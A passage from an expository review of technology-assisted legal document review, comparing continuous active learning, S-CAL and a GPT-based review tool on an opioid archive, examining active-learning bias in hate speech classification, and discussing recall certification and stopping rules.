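Some lawyers worried about starting from keywords and then following the model's ranking. Schieneman and Gricks (2013) argued in *The Implications of Rule 26(g) on the Use of Technology-Assisted Review* that documents chosen in these ways may not represent all the relevant ones, so a model trained on them could overlook a whole class of documents. Choosing training documents at random also gives the responding party less room to steer the search, which matters to an opponent who distrusts that party.

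*Comments On “The Implications Of Rule 26(G)”* (Grossman and Cormack, 2014) replied in the same law journal. The experiments on the eight matters addressed cost. Cormack and Grossman also argue that random samples have their own bias, toward common kinds of document. Suppose a collection has 1,000,000 emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, and 1% of each are relevant. A random training set of 1,100 documents would contain about ten relevant emails but only one relevant spreadsheet on average, and 37% of the time it would contain no relevant spreadsheets. The model might then classify every spreadsheet as irrelevant. A lawyer who suspected that spreadsheets mattered could search for relevant ones.

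Training on random documents throughout required much more review effort. Starting with a random set and then using CAL did better, and in seven of the matters it took at most 4,000 more documents than a keyword start. But it failed in Matter 203, where reaching 75% recall took 637,000 documents instead of the 6,000 needed with a keyword start. The 1,000 random documents included only two responsive ones, too few for the model to learn from, while a keyword start would have supplied about 34. Prevalence was only slightly higher in Matter 201, yet the random start required no extra documents there, so a lawyer could not easily tell beforehand which searches would fail.

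The reply is weaker on whether CAL misses some kinds of document. Cormack and Grossman find it hard to imagine that a bias would persist through many rounds of retraining, but the effort figures do not test whether it would.

Schieneman and Gricks also considered prevalences like those in the study too low for technology-assisted review. Cormack and Grossman replied that such levels were typical of their own cases, and that the objection may assume passive learning. They expected CAL's advantage to shrink but not disappear above 10% prevalence, a range they did not test.

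As a compromise, some commercial tools mix random documents into the ranking. O'Halloran and colleagues compared one such tool with CAL in a live Irish lawsuit over an insurance company's failure. The commercial tool gave reviewers a mix of 70% top-ranked documents, 20% with middling scores and 10% chosen at random. Ten barristers searched 169,000 documents for ten groups of requests. They used both tools on each group, with gaps between sessions to limit the effect of memory.

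The case settled before they could finish, but they measured recall for six of the ten groups. CAL had higher recall in all six, ranging from 56% to 93%, compared with 24% to 69% for the commercial tool. On the request about audit work, the barristers found 78% of the relevant documents with CAL after reading about 4,000, and 24% with the commercial tool after reading about 2,900. Across all ten groups, the average cost of finding a relevant document was €3.84 with CAL and €8.73 with the commercial tool.

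The random and middling documents probably account for part of the difference, since they took up nearly a third of the reviewers' time. But the tools also used different classifiers and settings, so the test cannot isolate the effect of the document mix. Cormack and Grossman also co-wrote the paper. After the test, the provider changed its tool to let users turn off the extra documents.

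## Language models and active learning on an opioid archive

CAL learns what a lawyer is looking for from the lawyer's labels, whereas a language model can start from written instructions. Senior lawyers on a large case already write such instructions for their human reviewers, in a protocol that can run to dozens of pages. *Beyond the Bar*, the first study of this approach in a live legal matter, gave GPT-4 such a protocol as its prompt. Quinn Emanuel's *The Evolving Landscape of AI in Defensive Document Discovery* (2026) describes generative tools as in regular use, but Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) notes that no legal authority has yet declared the tools' decisions about responsiveness reasonable.

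In June 2026 the US law firm Redgrave published *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, a working paper by Robert Keeling and three colleagues. They compared a language-model tool with a managed review, in which a team of lawyers reads documents in an order set by active learning. Both reviews covered the same 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. The language-model tool found 88% of the responsive documents, and the managed review found 64%. Cormack and Grossman, who originated CAL, reanalyzed the data in October and found that the gap practically disappears when both methods do the same task.

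### Two reviews of the same documents

Keeling explains in *Results Are In* that the request was deliberately hard. A document had to contain evidence of compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for federal requirements, not merely mention opioids or sales activity.

The language-model tool was aiR for Review, made by the software company Relativity. According to the product documentation, *aiR for Review*, the model judges each document separately against the prompt and does not learn from earlier ones. The order of reading therefore makes no difference. This review took about 18 hours of one lawyer's time.

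The managed review took 24 contract lawyers 1,123 hours. An older Relativity tool, which uses active learning, selected 34,409 documents for them to label, and they later labeled the other 10,595. Cimplifi, which ran the managed review, reports in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that the reviewers did not know they were part of a study.

A subject-matter expert then labeled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing aiR's results, and marked 73 as responsive. All the recall figures are based on those 73 documents. The document counts in the first two rows of the table are derived from the published percentages, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

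| Result in the expert's sample | aiR | Managed review |
|---|---|---|
| Documents selected | 224 | 120 |
| Responsive documents among them | 64 | 47 |
| Recall | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |
| Share of rejected documents that were responsive | 1% | 3% |

The recall intervals do not overlap, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. Keeling argues that retrieving more irrelevant documents to find more relevant ones is often worthwhile in a high-stakes case, because one missed document can change the strategy or the settlement. Keeling acknowledges aiR's lower precision and does not present the study as a benchmark for every matter. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, adds that the study counted close calls against aiR.

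### What the human filter removed

The two recall figures measure different tasks, as Cormack and Grossman point out in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*. In the managed review, a document counted as found only if the active-learning tool selected it and a contract lawyer then accepted it, whereas any document aiR selected counted as found. Cormack and Grossman call the first kind of result filtered and the second unfiltered.

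The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert called responsive. A filtered review could therefore reach at most about 66% recall, even if the lawyers read every document in the collection. The managed review nearly reached that limit, with 64% recall. The expert also rejected 61% of the documents that the contract lawyers accepted, so the lawyers were not simply stricter than the expert.

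| Recall by the expert's labels | aiR | Managed review |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered by the contract lawyers | 59.5% | 64% |
| Unfiltered | 88% | 97.2% |

The filtered results differ by only three or four documents in the sample. The unfiltered row compares selections of very different sizes. The active-learning tool reached 97.2% by selecting 76% of the collection, while aiR reached 88% by selecting about 22%. Cormack and Grossman accept that using active learning this way would probably cost too much. Their gain curves are a fairer test because they compare the methods at the same number of documents. In both tasks, the curves for active learning pass within sampling error of aiR's results. With filtering, standard CAL did better than either aiR or the managed review at every point.

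Active learning put about 97% of the responsive documents in front of the managed review's contract lawyers, who then rejected a third of them. According to Cameron, the review team's quality check had reported 100% recall. The team had sampled the documents set aside by the review, a check that cannot detect responsive documents that a reviewer has read and wrongly rejected. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, argue that a recall estimate is valid only if its labels are independent of the review. In lawsuits, the same review decisions are often used to train the model, decide when to stop the review and check the result.

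The original comparison can still be defended, because a company that uses a managed review loses the documents its reviewers reject, so 64% is a fair score for that workflow as a whole. But then aiR's workflow must also be scored as a whole. Keeling expects the documents aiR selects to go to people for possible review. If contract lawyers like those in the managed review did that work, recall would fall to about 60%. Reading the roughly 10,000 documents at the managed review's pace would add about 250 to 330 hours to the original 18. If nobody read them, the company would hand over about 7,200 documents that the expert would call non-responsive.

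### Learning from 2,000 labels

CAL requires a lot of reviewing when a collection contains many responsive documents, because reviewers read nearly all of them. The full Mallinckrodt collection holds 1.4 million documents, and about 100,000 would be responsive if the prevalence were 7.3%, as it was in the study's documents. Cormack and Grossman (2016), in *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification*, introduced a version called S-CAL, in which reviewers label only a sample of the documents CAL would have shown them.

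1. Train a first classifier as CAL does and rank the documents.
2. Take the highest-ranked documents as a batch, with batches growing by a tenth each time as in the 2015 version of CAL.
3. Label every document in a small batch. When a batch is larger than a set limit, label only a random sample of that size.
4. Set the whole batch aside, retrain on all the labels so far and rank the remaining documents. Repeat until none remain.
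5. Train a final classifier on all the labels and use it to rank the whole collection.

Because the batches keep growing, the number of batches rises only with the logarithm of the collection's size. About 70 batches cover 45,000 documents, and about 105 cover 1.4 million. With a limit of 35 labels per batch, the smaller collection needs about 2,000 labels and the larger about 3,200. The searcher can also run steps 1 to 4 on a random sample of fixed size, so that the number of labels stops growing with the collection.

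The same labels provide an estimate of recall. Suppose a reviewer labels 35 documents from a batch of 700 and finds 14 responsive. Each labeled document stands for 20, so the batch contains about 280 responsive documents. Summing these estimates over all batches gives the total for the collection. To estimate recall at a cutoff in the final ranking, S-CAL can add up the labeled responsive documents above the cutoff, weighted in the same way, and divide by the total. A lawyer can then choose a cutoff from an estimated gain curve.

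Cormack and Grossman trained S-CAL on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' labels, leaving out the expert's sample, and repeated the test 20 times. On average, S-CAL matched aiR to about the precision the sample allowed. It did better than the managed review's active-learning tool. Converting the text to numbers takes less than an hour, after which S-CAL trains and ranks the documents in eight seconds on ordinary hardware. S-CAL eventually reaches 100% recall and aiR does not, but any method that ranks every document reaches 100% if the reviewer reads to the end.

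At the managed review's pace, S-CAL's 2,000 labels would take 50 to 65 hours of human time, compared with 18 hours for aiR. Its recall estimate also uses the standard of whoever supplies the labels, so in this case it could not reveal that the contract lawyers and the expert disagreed. *Total Recall, Language Processing, and Software Engineering* (2018) notes that training on a limited set of examples gives up some of the active learner's ability to adapt. If a reviewer found a new kind of responsive document late in the search, the next classifier in ordinary CAL would learn from it, but S-CAL's final classifier would not.

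Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Relativity sells aiR and promotes the Redgrave study on its website. Cormack and Grossman have sought a patent on S-CAL, titled *Systems and methods for a scalable continuous active learning approach to information classification*. Redgrave gave Cormack and Grossman the data that made the reanalysis possible.

### How disagreement limits measured recall

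The TREC tests showed that disagreement between assessors lowers measured recall, and the Redgrave study relied on a single expert. Researchers measure agreement by overlap, which is the number of documents that both reviewers mark responsive divided by the number that at least one marks responsive. Cormack and Grossman compare the overlaps in this case with figures from earlier studies.

| Labels compared | Overlap |
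|---|---|
| Expert and contract lawyers | 0.322 |
| Expert and S-CAL | 0.361 |
| Expert and aiR, liberal setting | 0.275 |
| Expert and aiR, strict setting | 0.421 |
| Different professional reviewers, earlier studies | 0.158 to 0.350 |
| The same archivist at different times | 0.602 to 0.806 |

The liberal setting, which produced aiR's 88% recall, includes documents that the tool marked "marginal" or "error". The strict setting includes only those marked "responsive" or "highly responsive", and it had the highest overlap with the expert of anything tested in this case. This result favors aiR but gets little attention in the reanalysis. S-CAL agreed with the expert slightly more than the contract lawyers who had trained it did, but in a sample this small the difference is only a few documents.

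We can calculate from the overlap how much measured recall is lost to disagreement alone. If two reviewers mark equal numbers of documents as responsive and their overlap is J, each has marked 2J / (1 + J) of the other's responsive documents. A search that perfectly reproduced one professional's labels could therefore score from 27% recall (at an overlap of 0.158) to 52% (at 0.350) when checked by another professional. Even the archivist's own labels, made at different times, would score only about 75% to 89% against each other.

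The Redgrave expert also changed some labels after Keeling's team showed him aiR's reasoning for 151 documents that he had marked non-responsive and aiR had selected. He changed 10 to responsive, and Cameron reports that he moved another six to borderline. By his revised labels, he had first missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. The changes would raise aiR's recall only from 88% to 89%, but they could not have lowered it, because he re-reviewed only documents aiR had selected. Cameron also objects that no second expert checked whether he was right to change the labels or had merely been persuaded by aiR's reasoning.

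The confidence intervals show only how much recall might have varied with a different sample of 1,000 documents, assuming the same expert labeled them in the same way.

### Other collections and other prompts

These results come from only one legal matter, one managed review and one attempt at writing prompts. Redgrave has kept its prompts confidential, so nobody else can test how much the wording mattered. *Judging the Judges* (2025) cites experiments in which simple paraphrases of a prompt changed how well language models judged relevance. The opioid litigation was also widely reported, so a language model may know more about it than about an obscure dispute.

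Rarer positives could make aiR much less precise. In the expert's sample, it selected 160 of the 927 non-responsive documents, or 17%. If it made errors at the same rate on the full 1.4 million documents and only 1% were responsive, it would select about 250,000 documents, of which about 5% would be responsive. The study's documents were not a random subset, so the others may be easier to reject. Low prevalence tends to reduce precision, as Keeling says, but precision can still be high. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier legal searches that reached 67% to 88% precision at prevalences of 0.3% to 1.5%, though the requests were different.

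Nobody outside Relativity can work out what running aiR on the full collection would cost, because Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman how large the subscription's allowance is or how much it charges for going over it. Prices elsewhere suggest that language models are usually cheaper than people. In the *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026), 18 of the 23 respondents who priced both put language-model review in a lower price band per document than review by on-site attorneys.

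Combining the two approaches could limit the number of documents a language model has to read. For instance, the model could supply the 2,000 labels for S-CAL instead of reading all 1.4 million documents, although the classifier would then learn the model's mistakes. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) describes language-model labels as considerably cheaper than human ones, but warns that the models can be easily fooled. McQuillen and McCann (2026), in *AI and the evolution of document review and production*, recommend using CAL and generative AI together under human oversight, though this is practical advice from a law firm rather than an experimental result.

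Huo, Parry and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search*, treat CAL as one of several policies for a search in which a language model judges the documents. They note that CAL could behave differently when the judge is not a human. The classifier can retrain while a human reads, but a language model might label many documents before the next ranking is ready.

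Their experiments tested other policies, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on a standard search collection. The most successful policy wrote several versions of the query at the start and kept a ranked list of results for each. Whenever a list produced a relevant document, the program moved that list to the front. When each search ended after a fixed number of irrelevant documents in a row, this policy found more relevant documents than reading down a single list did, for all four ranking methods. It also needed more judgments, because a relevant document from any list kept the search going.

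## Finding kinds of hate speech missing from the starting examples

The tests on eight legal matters counted documents rather than kinds of document, so they don't show whether a review that starts from keywords can miss a whole kind. Researchers who study hate speech face the same question, and some of their tests count the kinds.

Suppose a pool contains 10,000 comments, of which 100 are hateful. Of the 450 comments that mention mosques, 90 are hateful, and of the 50 that mention synagogues, 10 are. The other 9,500 are harmless. The starting examples are 20 hateful comments about mosques, found by keyword search, and 20 random comments used as negatives. A classifier trained on these 40 gives medium or high scores to comments that mention mosques and about 0.02 to everything else, including every comment about synagogues.

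Uncertainty sampling then picks mosque comments with scores near 0.5, and the greedy policy picks the mosque comments with the highest scores. Each label improves the scores of other mosque comments but doesn't change those of synagogue comments. Nobody labels a hateful comment about a synagogue, so the model keeps scoring such comments low. Labeling one synagogue comment at random would probably not help either, because four in five are harmless, and labeling a harmless one would seem to confirm the low score.

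A greedy search can still find hate speech unlike its starting examples if it runs long enough. Once the mosque comments run out, it has to choose among about 9,550 comments with nearly equal scores, 10 of them hateful. Finding the first of the 10 would take about 870 more labels on average, and the model could then find the others quickly. But a reviewer who gave up after 500 misses in a row would have a 58% chance of stopping before finding any of them.

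Overall scores can hide a classifier's failure to find some kinds of hate speech. Suppose that, of 100 hateful comments, the finished classifier flags 85, all about mosques, and also flags 15 harmless comments. Its recall, precision and F1 are all 0.85. Another classifier that flags 77 hateful comments about mosques, 8 about synagogues and 15 harmless comments gets the same three scores.

Searches of real text get stuck in the same way. Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen (2007), in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*, call this the missed cluster effect. They report that after 100 rounds of active learning on Reuters news stories, about a third of the relevant stories were in clusters the search had missed. Starting with random examples doesn't always prevent this. Their searches began with five random positives and five random negatives, but on stories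 about war, uncertainty sampling reached only 54% recall after 200 rounds, compared with 77% for a classifier trained on all the available labels. Uncertainty sampling's precision was 83%, so someone checking the flagged stories would have seen little wrong.

Attenberg and Provost studied uncertainty sampling on a pool of newsgroup posts where about one in 80 was positive. The classifier improved quickly, stalled for a long time and then improved again. They tracked each positive's place in the model's ranking and found that, during the stall, whole groups of positives stayed among the posts scored as probably negative. The search reached these groups only after it had used up the posts the model was less certain about. Some groups had still not moved up the ranking by the end, when the model looked very good by its overall score.

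### Starting with hate speech against one religion

Silcock and Löwe deliberately used a biased starting set to measure its effect. Their pool contained 31,587 social media comments, of which 424 (1.34%) were positives, meaning they expressed hatred of a religious group. Annotators had recorded which of eight groups, including atheists, each comment targeted. Every search started with 50 positives, all aimed at Muslims, and 50 random negatives. The other seven groups accounted for 240 of the 424 positives.

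Random sampling and eight active strategies each selected 1,000 more comments over ten rounds. After each round, the researchers retrained the classifier, a small language model called DistilRoBERTa. They ran every strategy 25 times and tested the final classifiers on separate comments. They also ran a similar test on news articles, with world news and sports as the positives. They reduced the positives to 1% of the pool and included only world news in the starting set.

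| Strategy | Hate speech: missing groups recognized | Hate speech: Muslims recognized | Hate speech: F1 | News: sports recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 17% | 49% | 0.13 | 56% |
| Least confidence | 2% | 10% | 0.06 | 90% |
| Core-Set | 16% | 30% | 0.10 | 90% |
| Discriminative | 55% | 53% | 0.16 | 91% |
| Discriminative, balanced (version 1) | 37% | 34% | 0.18 | 91% |
| Discriminative, balanced (version 2) | 12% | 29% | 0.14 | 90% |

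Each percentage is a share of the test set's positives of that kind. Least confidence is Lewis and Gale's uncertainty sampling, and Core-Set picks the items farthest from any labeled one. On hate speech, the three strategies left out of the table recognized 9% to 14% of the missing groups.

The F1 scores barely reflect these differences. The scores for random sampling and discriminative active learning, 0.13 and 0.16, are not statistically significantly different, yet one classifier recognizes three times as much of the missing hate speech as the other.

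A social scientist measuring hate speech could reach quite different conclusions depending on which of these classifiers they used. In the test set, 43% of the positives target Muslims. The share would be about 68% among the positives that the random-sampling classifier recognizes, and about 42% among those that the discriminative active learning classifier recognizes. These two estimates leave out the many false alarms. Precision stayed below 0.2 for every strategy, and the discriminative classifier's F1 and recall imply that only about one in ten of the comments it flagged was a positive.

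A classifier can also raise its recall on groups missing from the starting set by flagging more text overall. Silcock and Löwe therefore compare recall on those groups with recall on hate speech against Muslims, the group in the starting set. Discriminative active learning recognized about the same share of that hate speech as random sampling did, so most of its advantage comes from the missing groups.

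Tunnel vision only partly explains least confidence's 2% result. Its classifier recognized just 10% of hate speech against Muslims, although it had 50 examples to learn from. When the starting positives came from all eight groups, it still recognized only 5% of the whole class, so the strategy failed on this task even without a biased start.

Least confidence was better than random sampling at finding hateful comments, including those from the missing groups. It selected 69 positives for labeling, about 27 of them from the missing groups, while 1,000 random comments would contain about 12 positives, 8 of them from those groups. But its classifier was worse than the one trained on random comments, possibly because uncertainty sampling fills the training set with harmless comments that look hateful. This could make the classifier less likely to flag comments as hateful.

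Discriminative active learning was better by both standards. It selected 101 positives, 94 of them from the missing groups. After 3% of the pool was labeled, it had found 39% of the hate speech that the starting set left out.

### Choosing comments unlike the labeled ones

Discriminative active learning ignores the question of which comments are hateful. It looks for comments that differ from everything labeled so far, as follows.

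1. Train the classifier on the labeled comments, and describe every comment by the numbers that the classifier computes just before its final decision.
2. Train another network, the discriminator, to tell labeled comments from a random sample of unlabeled ones.
3. Select the five comments that the discriminator most confidently identifies as unlabeled.
4. Treat those five as labeled and train a new discriminator. Repeat until the batch contains 100 comments.
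5. Have the annotator label the batch, and return to step 1.

Step 4 keeps the batch from filling up with near-copies, because once the batch contains a few comments of one sort, similar comments no longer look unlabeled. The method doesn't use the classifier's predicted probabilities, so a misleadingly low score can't keep a comment out of the batch. Unlike the density methods for sky surveys, it doesn't require the missing kind of hate speech to form a tight group.

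It is less clear why about 10% of the comments that the method selected were positives, roughly eight times the random rate. In the example pool, synagogue comments are unlike the labeled ones, but so are thousands of harmless comments about other things. One possible reason is that the descriptions come from a classifier trained on hate speech, so they may separate hateful comments of any kind from ordinary ones.

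But Core-Set also selects items far from the labeled set, and it recognized no more of the missing groups than random sampling did. Silcock and Löwe say their experiments do not explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the two methods used different representations of the comments. Core-Set measured distances with an average over all the words in a comment, while the discriminator used the classifier's last internal layer, which training shapes most directly for the task.

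On the news articles, discriminative active learning, which looks for unfamiliar items, selected fewer positives than least confidence (83 compared with 219) and had a lower F1 (0.63 compared with 0.73). Nearly every strategy recovered sports anyway. About 50–60% of the articles that the classifier marked as positive were positive, compared with 10% of the comments, so a few labeled sports articles were probably enough for it to recognize the rest.

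The balanced versions are meant to avoid this problem by drawing from both predicted positives and predicted negatives. They helped on the news articles, but on hate speech, where the predictions were mostly wrong, they recovered less of the missing groups than the plain method did.

The study covers only two data sets and one classifier, and the bias mattered in only one of the data sets. The test set contained 63 comments aimed at the missing groups, 45 of them at Jews or Christians. It therefore provides little evidence about the smallest groups, such as Hindus, who were the target of three comments.

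### Does continuous active learning miss whole topics?

Continuous active learning (CAL) always selects the item most likely to be positive, and none of Silcock and Löwe's strategies does this. (One of them, contrastive active learning, shares the initials but is a different method.) They also ended each search after a fixed number of labels and then tested a classifier, whereas legal reviewers continue until they have found most of the relevant documents. The idea that CAL has tunnel vision is therefore an inference from these results, and the direct evidence on CAL is more reassuring.

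In *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, Cormack and Grossman (2015) simulated reviews of topics with several facets. Continuous active learning (CAL) reached high recall on each facet as well as overall. They conclude that the results ease the concern that CAL might exclude "identifiable categories of relevant information". However, experimenters can measure recall only for facets that somebody has identified, so the results don't show whether CAL misses others.

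Results from the version of CAL that starts with one relevant document are indirect evidence against severe tunnel vision. A single document can hardly represent every kind, so if tunnel vision were severe, the results should depend heavily on the starting document. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* found that the choice made little difference. At very high recall, the gain curves were also indistinguishable from that of a review started with a keyword search.

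In *FOMO*, Roitblat (2020) asked whether the documents a review misses contain anything new. The test collection had 1,676 microaggressions (remarks that express prejudice, often indirectly) and 2,000 other messages. Roitblat divided the microaggressions into 100 topics using topic modeling, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share, and then simulated CAL until it had found 81% of the microaggressions. These included at least one from every topic, and a classifier trained on random messages gave the same result.

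The test was easy to pass because nearly half the messages were positives and the topics were thoroughly mixed through the collection. A random starting set of 100 messages would contain about 46 positives, already spread over many topics. In another account of the study, *Is there something I'm missing?* (2020), Roitblat reports that the 314 microaggressions CAL missed covered 92 of the 100 topics. Since the missed fifth of the positives contained nearly every topic, almost any large selection of positives would too.

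Roitblat also analyzed almost 12 million web pages in 64 categories, the rarest of which appeared on about one page in 700,000. In 95% of random orderings, the first 18.4% of the pages included every category. But a random ordering doesn't favor pages similar to those already found, as a model's ranking can, so this result doesn't show how well a search that follows a model's ranking would cover the categories.

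Roitblat's probability model makes the same assumption. Suppose a review finds 100,000 relevant documents and misses 25,000. If the found documents are a random sample of the relevant ones, a topic that accounts for one in every 33,381 relevant documents has a 5% chance of being absent from the found documents and a 53% chance of appearing among the missed ones. The product is 2.6%, which Roitblat treats as the maximum chance that further searching would find a new topic.

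Rarer topics can do worse than that even when the misses are random. At 80% recall, a fact recorded in only one document has a 20% chance of being missed, and that fact may decide the case. When the misses are not random, the model can fail completely. In the pool of comments, a review that found all 90 hateful comments about mosques and nothing else would have 90% recall. Under the model, the chance that 90 random positives include none about synagogues is below 1 in 10,000, yet this review would miss the synagogue comments every time.

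Several differences can explain why Silcock and Löwe found a problem and the studies of CAL did not. Positives were rare in the hate speech pool, and the starting set was deliberately one-sided. Roitblat also uses a different measure, counting a topic as covered once the review has found a single example. By that standard, the 27 comments that least confidence found would be a good result.

High overall recall also guarantees some coverage of the groups missing from the starting examples. Those groups made up 57% of the hate speech, so a search that found 80% of all the positives would have to find at least 65% of theirs. The same search could still miss every positive in a group that held less than 20% of the total. No test has combined a rare class, starting examples of only one kind, and a CAL review scored on how well it finds the small groups.

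### Asking people to find new kinds

Velipasaoglu and colleagues tried to widen the search automatically. After 50 rounds of uncertainty sampling, their program picked ten words that were unusually common in the labeled stories and appeared in about half of them. It then selected only stories containing at least one of the ten words, and chose new words each round. When the target was stories about war, positives were about 15 times as common among the filtered stories as in the unlabeled pool, and the classifier had been rejecting most of them. Recall on war rose from 54% to about 69%. Across 43 categories, the average relative gain was only 5.1%, and the smallest categories did not benefit.

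Attenberg and Provost would have people search for the missing kinds, because people can think of kinds that the model has never seen. They suggest starting with this search and switching to uncertainty sampling when the improvement per unit of cost falls below a threshold. On the newsgroup posts, where finding one example cost as much as eight labels, the switch came after people had found about 250 examples, at a cost equal to about 2,000 labels. The combined method produced a very good classifier at a much lower total cost than either method alone.

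*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* proves how much one found example can help. Suppose items lie along a line from 0 to 1, the positives fill a single interval, and the learner may misclassify at most a share ε of the items. Using labels alone, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels, because an interval slightly longer than ε could be anywhere and each negative label rules out only a short stretch.

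Once someone supplies a positive, the learner can find each end of the interval by binary search. It requests a label for the item midway between a known positive and a known negative, keeps the half that contains the boundary, and repeats. This takes on the order of log(1/ε) labels. For ε = 0.001, the learner needs about 20 labels instead of around 1,000.

If the positives fill k separate intervals, an example from one doesn't help locate the others, just as a hateful comment about a mosque doesn't help find those about synagogues. The searcher has to supply an example from each interval, so the paper's algorithm alternates between labeling and searching. In each search, a person looks for an item that every model consistent with the labels so far gets wrong. The algorithm needs at most k + log₂(1/ε) searches, or about 12 for two intervals and ε = 0.001.

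The proof assumes that the person always finds such an item if one exists, which is the hard part in practice. Somebody who has never thought of synagogues will report that nothing is missing. Attenberg and Provost warn that search engines and their users have biases of their own, and that the cost per example probably rises as the easy kinds run out. In their experience, fixed keyword filters are worse than human searchers because the filters are less flexible. If the same filter selects the test data, testing cannot reveal what the filter left out. Attenberg and Provost recommend tools that steer people away from examples the model already recognizes.

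### Making each further example worth less

Active search as Garnett and colleagues define it has no reason to leave a productive group, because every positive counts the same. Nguyen and Garnett change the utility so that each further positive of the same kind adds less. If the search has found m positives of some kind, that kind contributes ln(1 + m) to the total. With one label left, the expected gain from an item is

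Σ p_c × [ln(m_c + 2) − ln(m_c + 1)]

where the sum covers every kind c, p_c is the item's probability of being a positive of that kind, and m_c is the number found so far.

Suppose the searcher has 20 hateful comments about mosques and none about synagogues.

| Candidate | Probability of being hateful | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Comment about a mosque | 0.90 | 0.042 |
| Comment about a synagogue | 0.10 | 0.069 |
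| Comment about a synagogue, scored by a biased model | 0.02 | 0.014 |

At a probability of 0.10, the synagogue comment is the better choice, although it is only one-ninth as likely to be hateful as the mosque comment. At 0.02, the score from the example pool, the rule continues with mosque comments. It would turn to synagogue comments only after finding 64 hateful comments about mosques, assuming it could still find mosque comments with a 0.90 probability of being hateful. Diminishing returns therefore shorten the time the search spends on one kind of hate speech, but the search still depends on the biased scores.

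For larger budgets, Nguyen and Garnett adapt ENS, the policy from the drug searches that plans as if all the remaining labels went to one final batch. The value of a batch is no longer a sum of probabilities, so their policy takes the logarithm of the expected number of finds of each kind. This overestimates the true value but is quick to compute.

Searching for variety can reduce the total number of hits. In a search for compounds with nine kinds of activity, ENS found 415 hits in 500 tests. A version of the new policy that values each kind by the square root of its count found 304, or 27% fewer. On the logarithmic scale, the ENS result scored the same as finding between three and four compounds of every kind, and the square-root version's result scored the same as finding nine of every kind. In a search for papers from nine conferences and journals, the logarithmic version found 434, only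 5% fewer than the 459 ENS found.

The hardness result for active search still holds with diminishing returns. The logarithm grows slowly but without limit, so a large enough hidden group can still outweigh everything else in the pool.

The policy also requires the number of kinds to be specified in advance and a model that estimates a probability for each. A chemist testing for nine known activities can meet these requirements, but Silcock and Löwe's researcher doesn't know which kinds are missing from the starting set. A researcher who did could simply search for them.

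## Certifying recall with a random sample

A company that stops a document review early may have to show its opponent, or a judge, that it has found enough of the responsive documents. It knows how many its reviewers have found, but recall also depends on how many remain unread.

Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) point out in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* that a rule that stops review after batches with few relevant documents has no particular connection to a recall target. Lawyers still often take a run of irrelevant documents as a sign that few relevant ones remain. In a price-fixing case about chemicals for polyurethane, the plaintiffs wanted each defendant to keep reviewing until two batches in a row were at most 5% to 10% responsive and contained nothing new or important. The special master's report, *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation* (Francis, 2021),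 accepts that the last batches show whether more review would be worth the expense.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels from the reviewed documents alone cannot give an upper bound on the number of responsive documents missed. Two collections can be identical except that none of the unreviewed documents is responsive in one and all of them are in the other. The review looks the same in both, so a method that is valid for every collection must allow for the possibility that all the unreviewed documents are responsive. A lawyer can rule this out by assuming that the model's scores are accurate, but any bound then depends on that assumption.

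Labeling a random sample of the unread documents puts an upper limit on how many responsive ones remain, though the limit is often loose. Suppose a review has found 800 responsive documents and left 90,000 unread. If 500 documents drawn at random from the unread ones all prove irrelevant, up to about 540 responsive documents could still remain at 95% confidence, and recall could be as low as 60%. Finding 500 irrelevant documents among those chosen by the model would not justify this limit.

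### Why stopping at the first good estimate fails

Suppose a lawyer labels a random sample before the review starts, finds 10 positives in it, and keeps those labels from the reviewers. After each batch, the lawyer checks how many of the 10 the review has reached. When the review has reached eight, estimated recall is 80%, and the lawyer stops.

*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that the common practice of stopping a review once it has found 8 of 10 randomly sampled positives falls short of its 80% recall target on average. If all the positives in the collection are listed in the order the review would reach them, the 10 sampled positives fall at random places in the list and divide it into 11 gaps of equal average length. The eighth lies 8/11 of the way along on average, so expected recall is 73%. The chance that true recall is below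 80% is 68%.

The error, which statisticians call sequential bias, comes from checking the estimate repeatedly and stopping the first time it reaches the target. If the sampled positives come early in the review, the estimate is too high and the lawyer stops, but if they come late, the lawyer keeps going until the estimate reaches the target. With 100 sampled positives, stopping at the 80th gives an expected recall of 79%, so the bias nearly disappears, but the review still misses its target 56% of the time.

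Repeated testing raises the chance of stopping too early, even if each test uses a new sample. Many lawyers review until the search seems complete, draw random documents from the unread pile, and stop if none is responsive. Otherwise they resume the review and test again later. If 1% of the unread documents are responsive, a sample of 100 contains none 37% of the time. If that rate hardly changes between tests, the chance of passing at least one of three tests is about 75%.

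Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification*, warn that this bias may be unacceptable when someone has to certify a result to a court. Dimm (2017), in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, adds that the zero-positives test is also likely to fail reviews whose recall is adequate. The test is attractive because it needs far fewer labels, about 1,200 at 1% prevalence compared with about 40,000 for the usual estimate of recall. Dimm proposes a multi-stage test that avoids the bias. The number of labels it needs depends on the recall the review achieved.

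### A stopping rule with a binomial bound

Lewis and colleagues also label a sample in advance, but their quantile binomial confidence bound (QBCB) rule requires the review to find more of the sample's positives.

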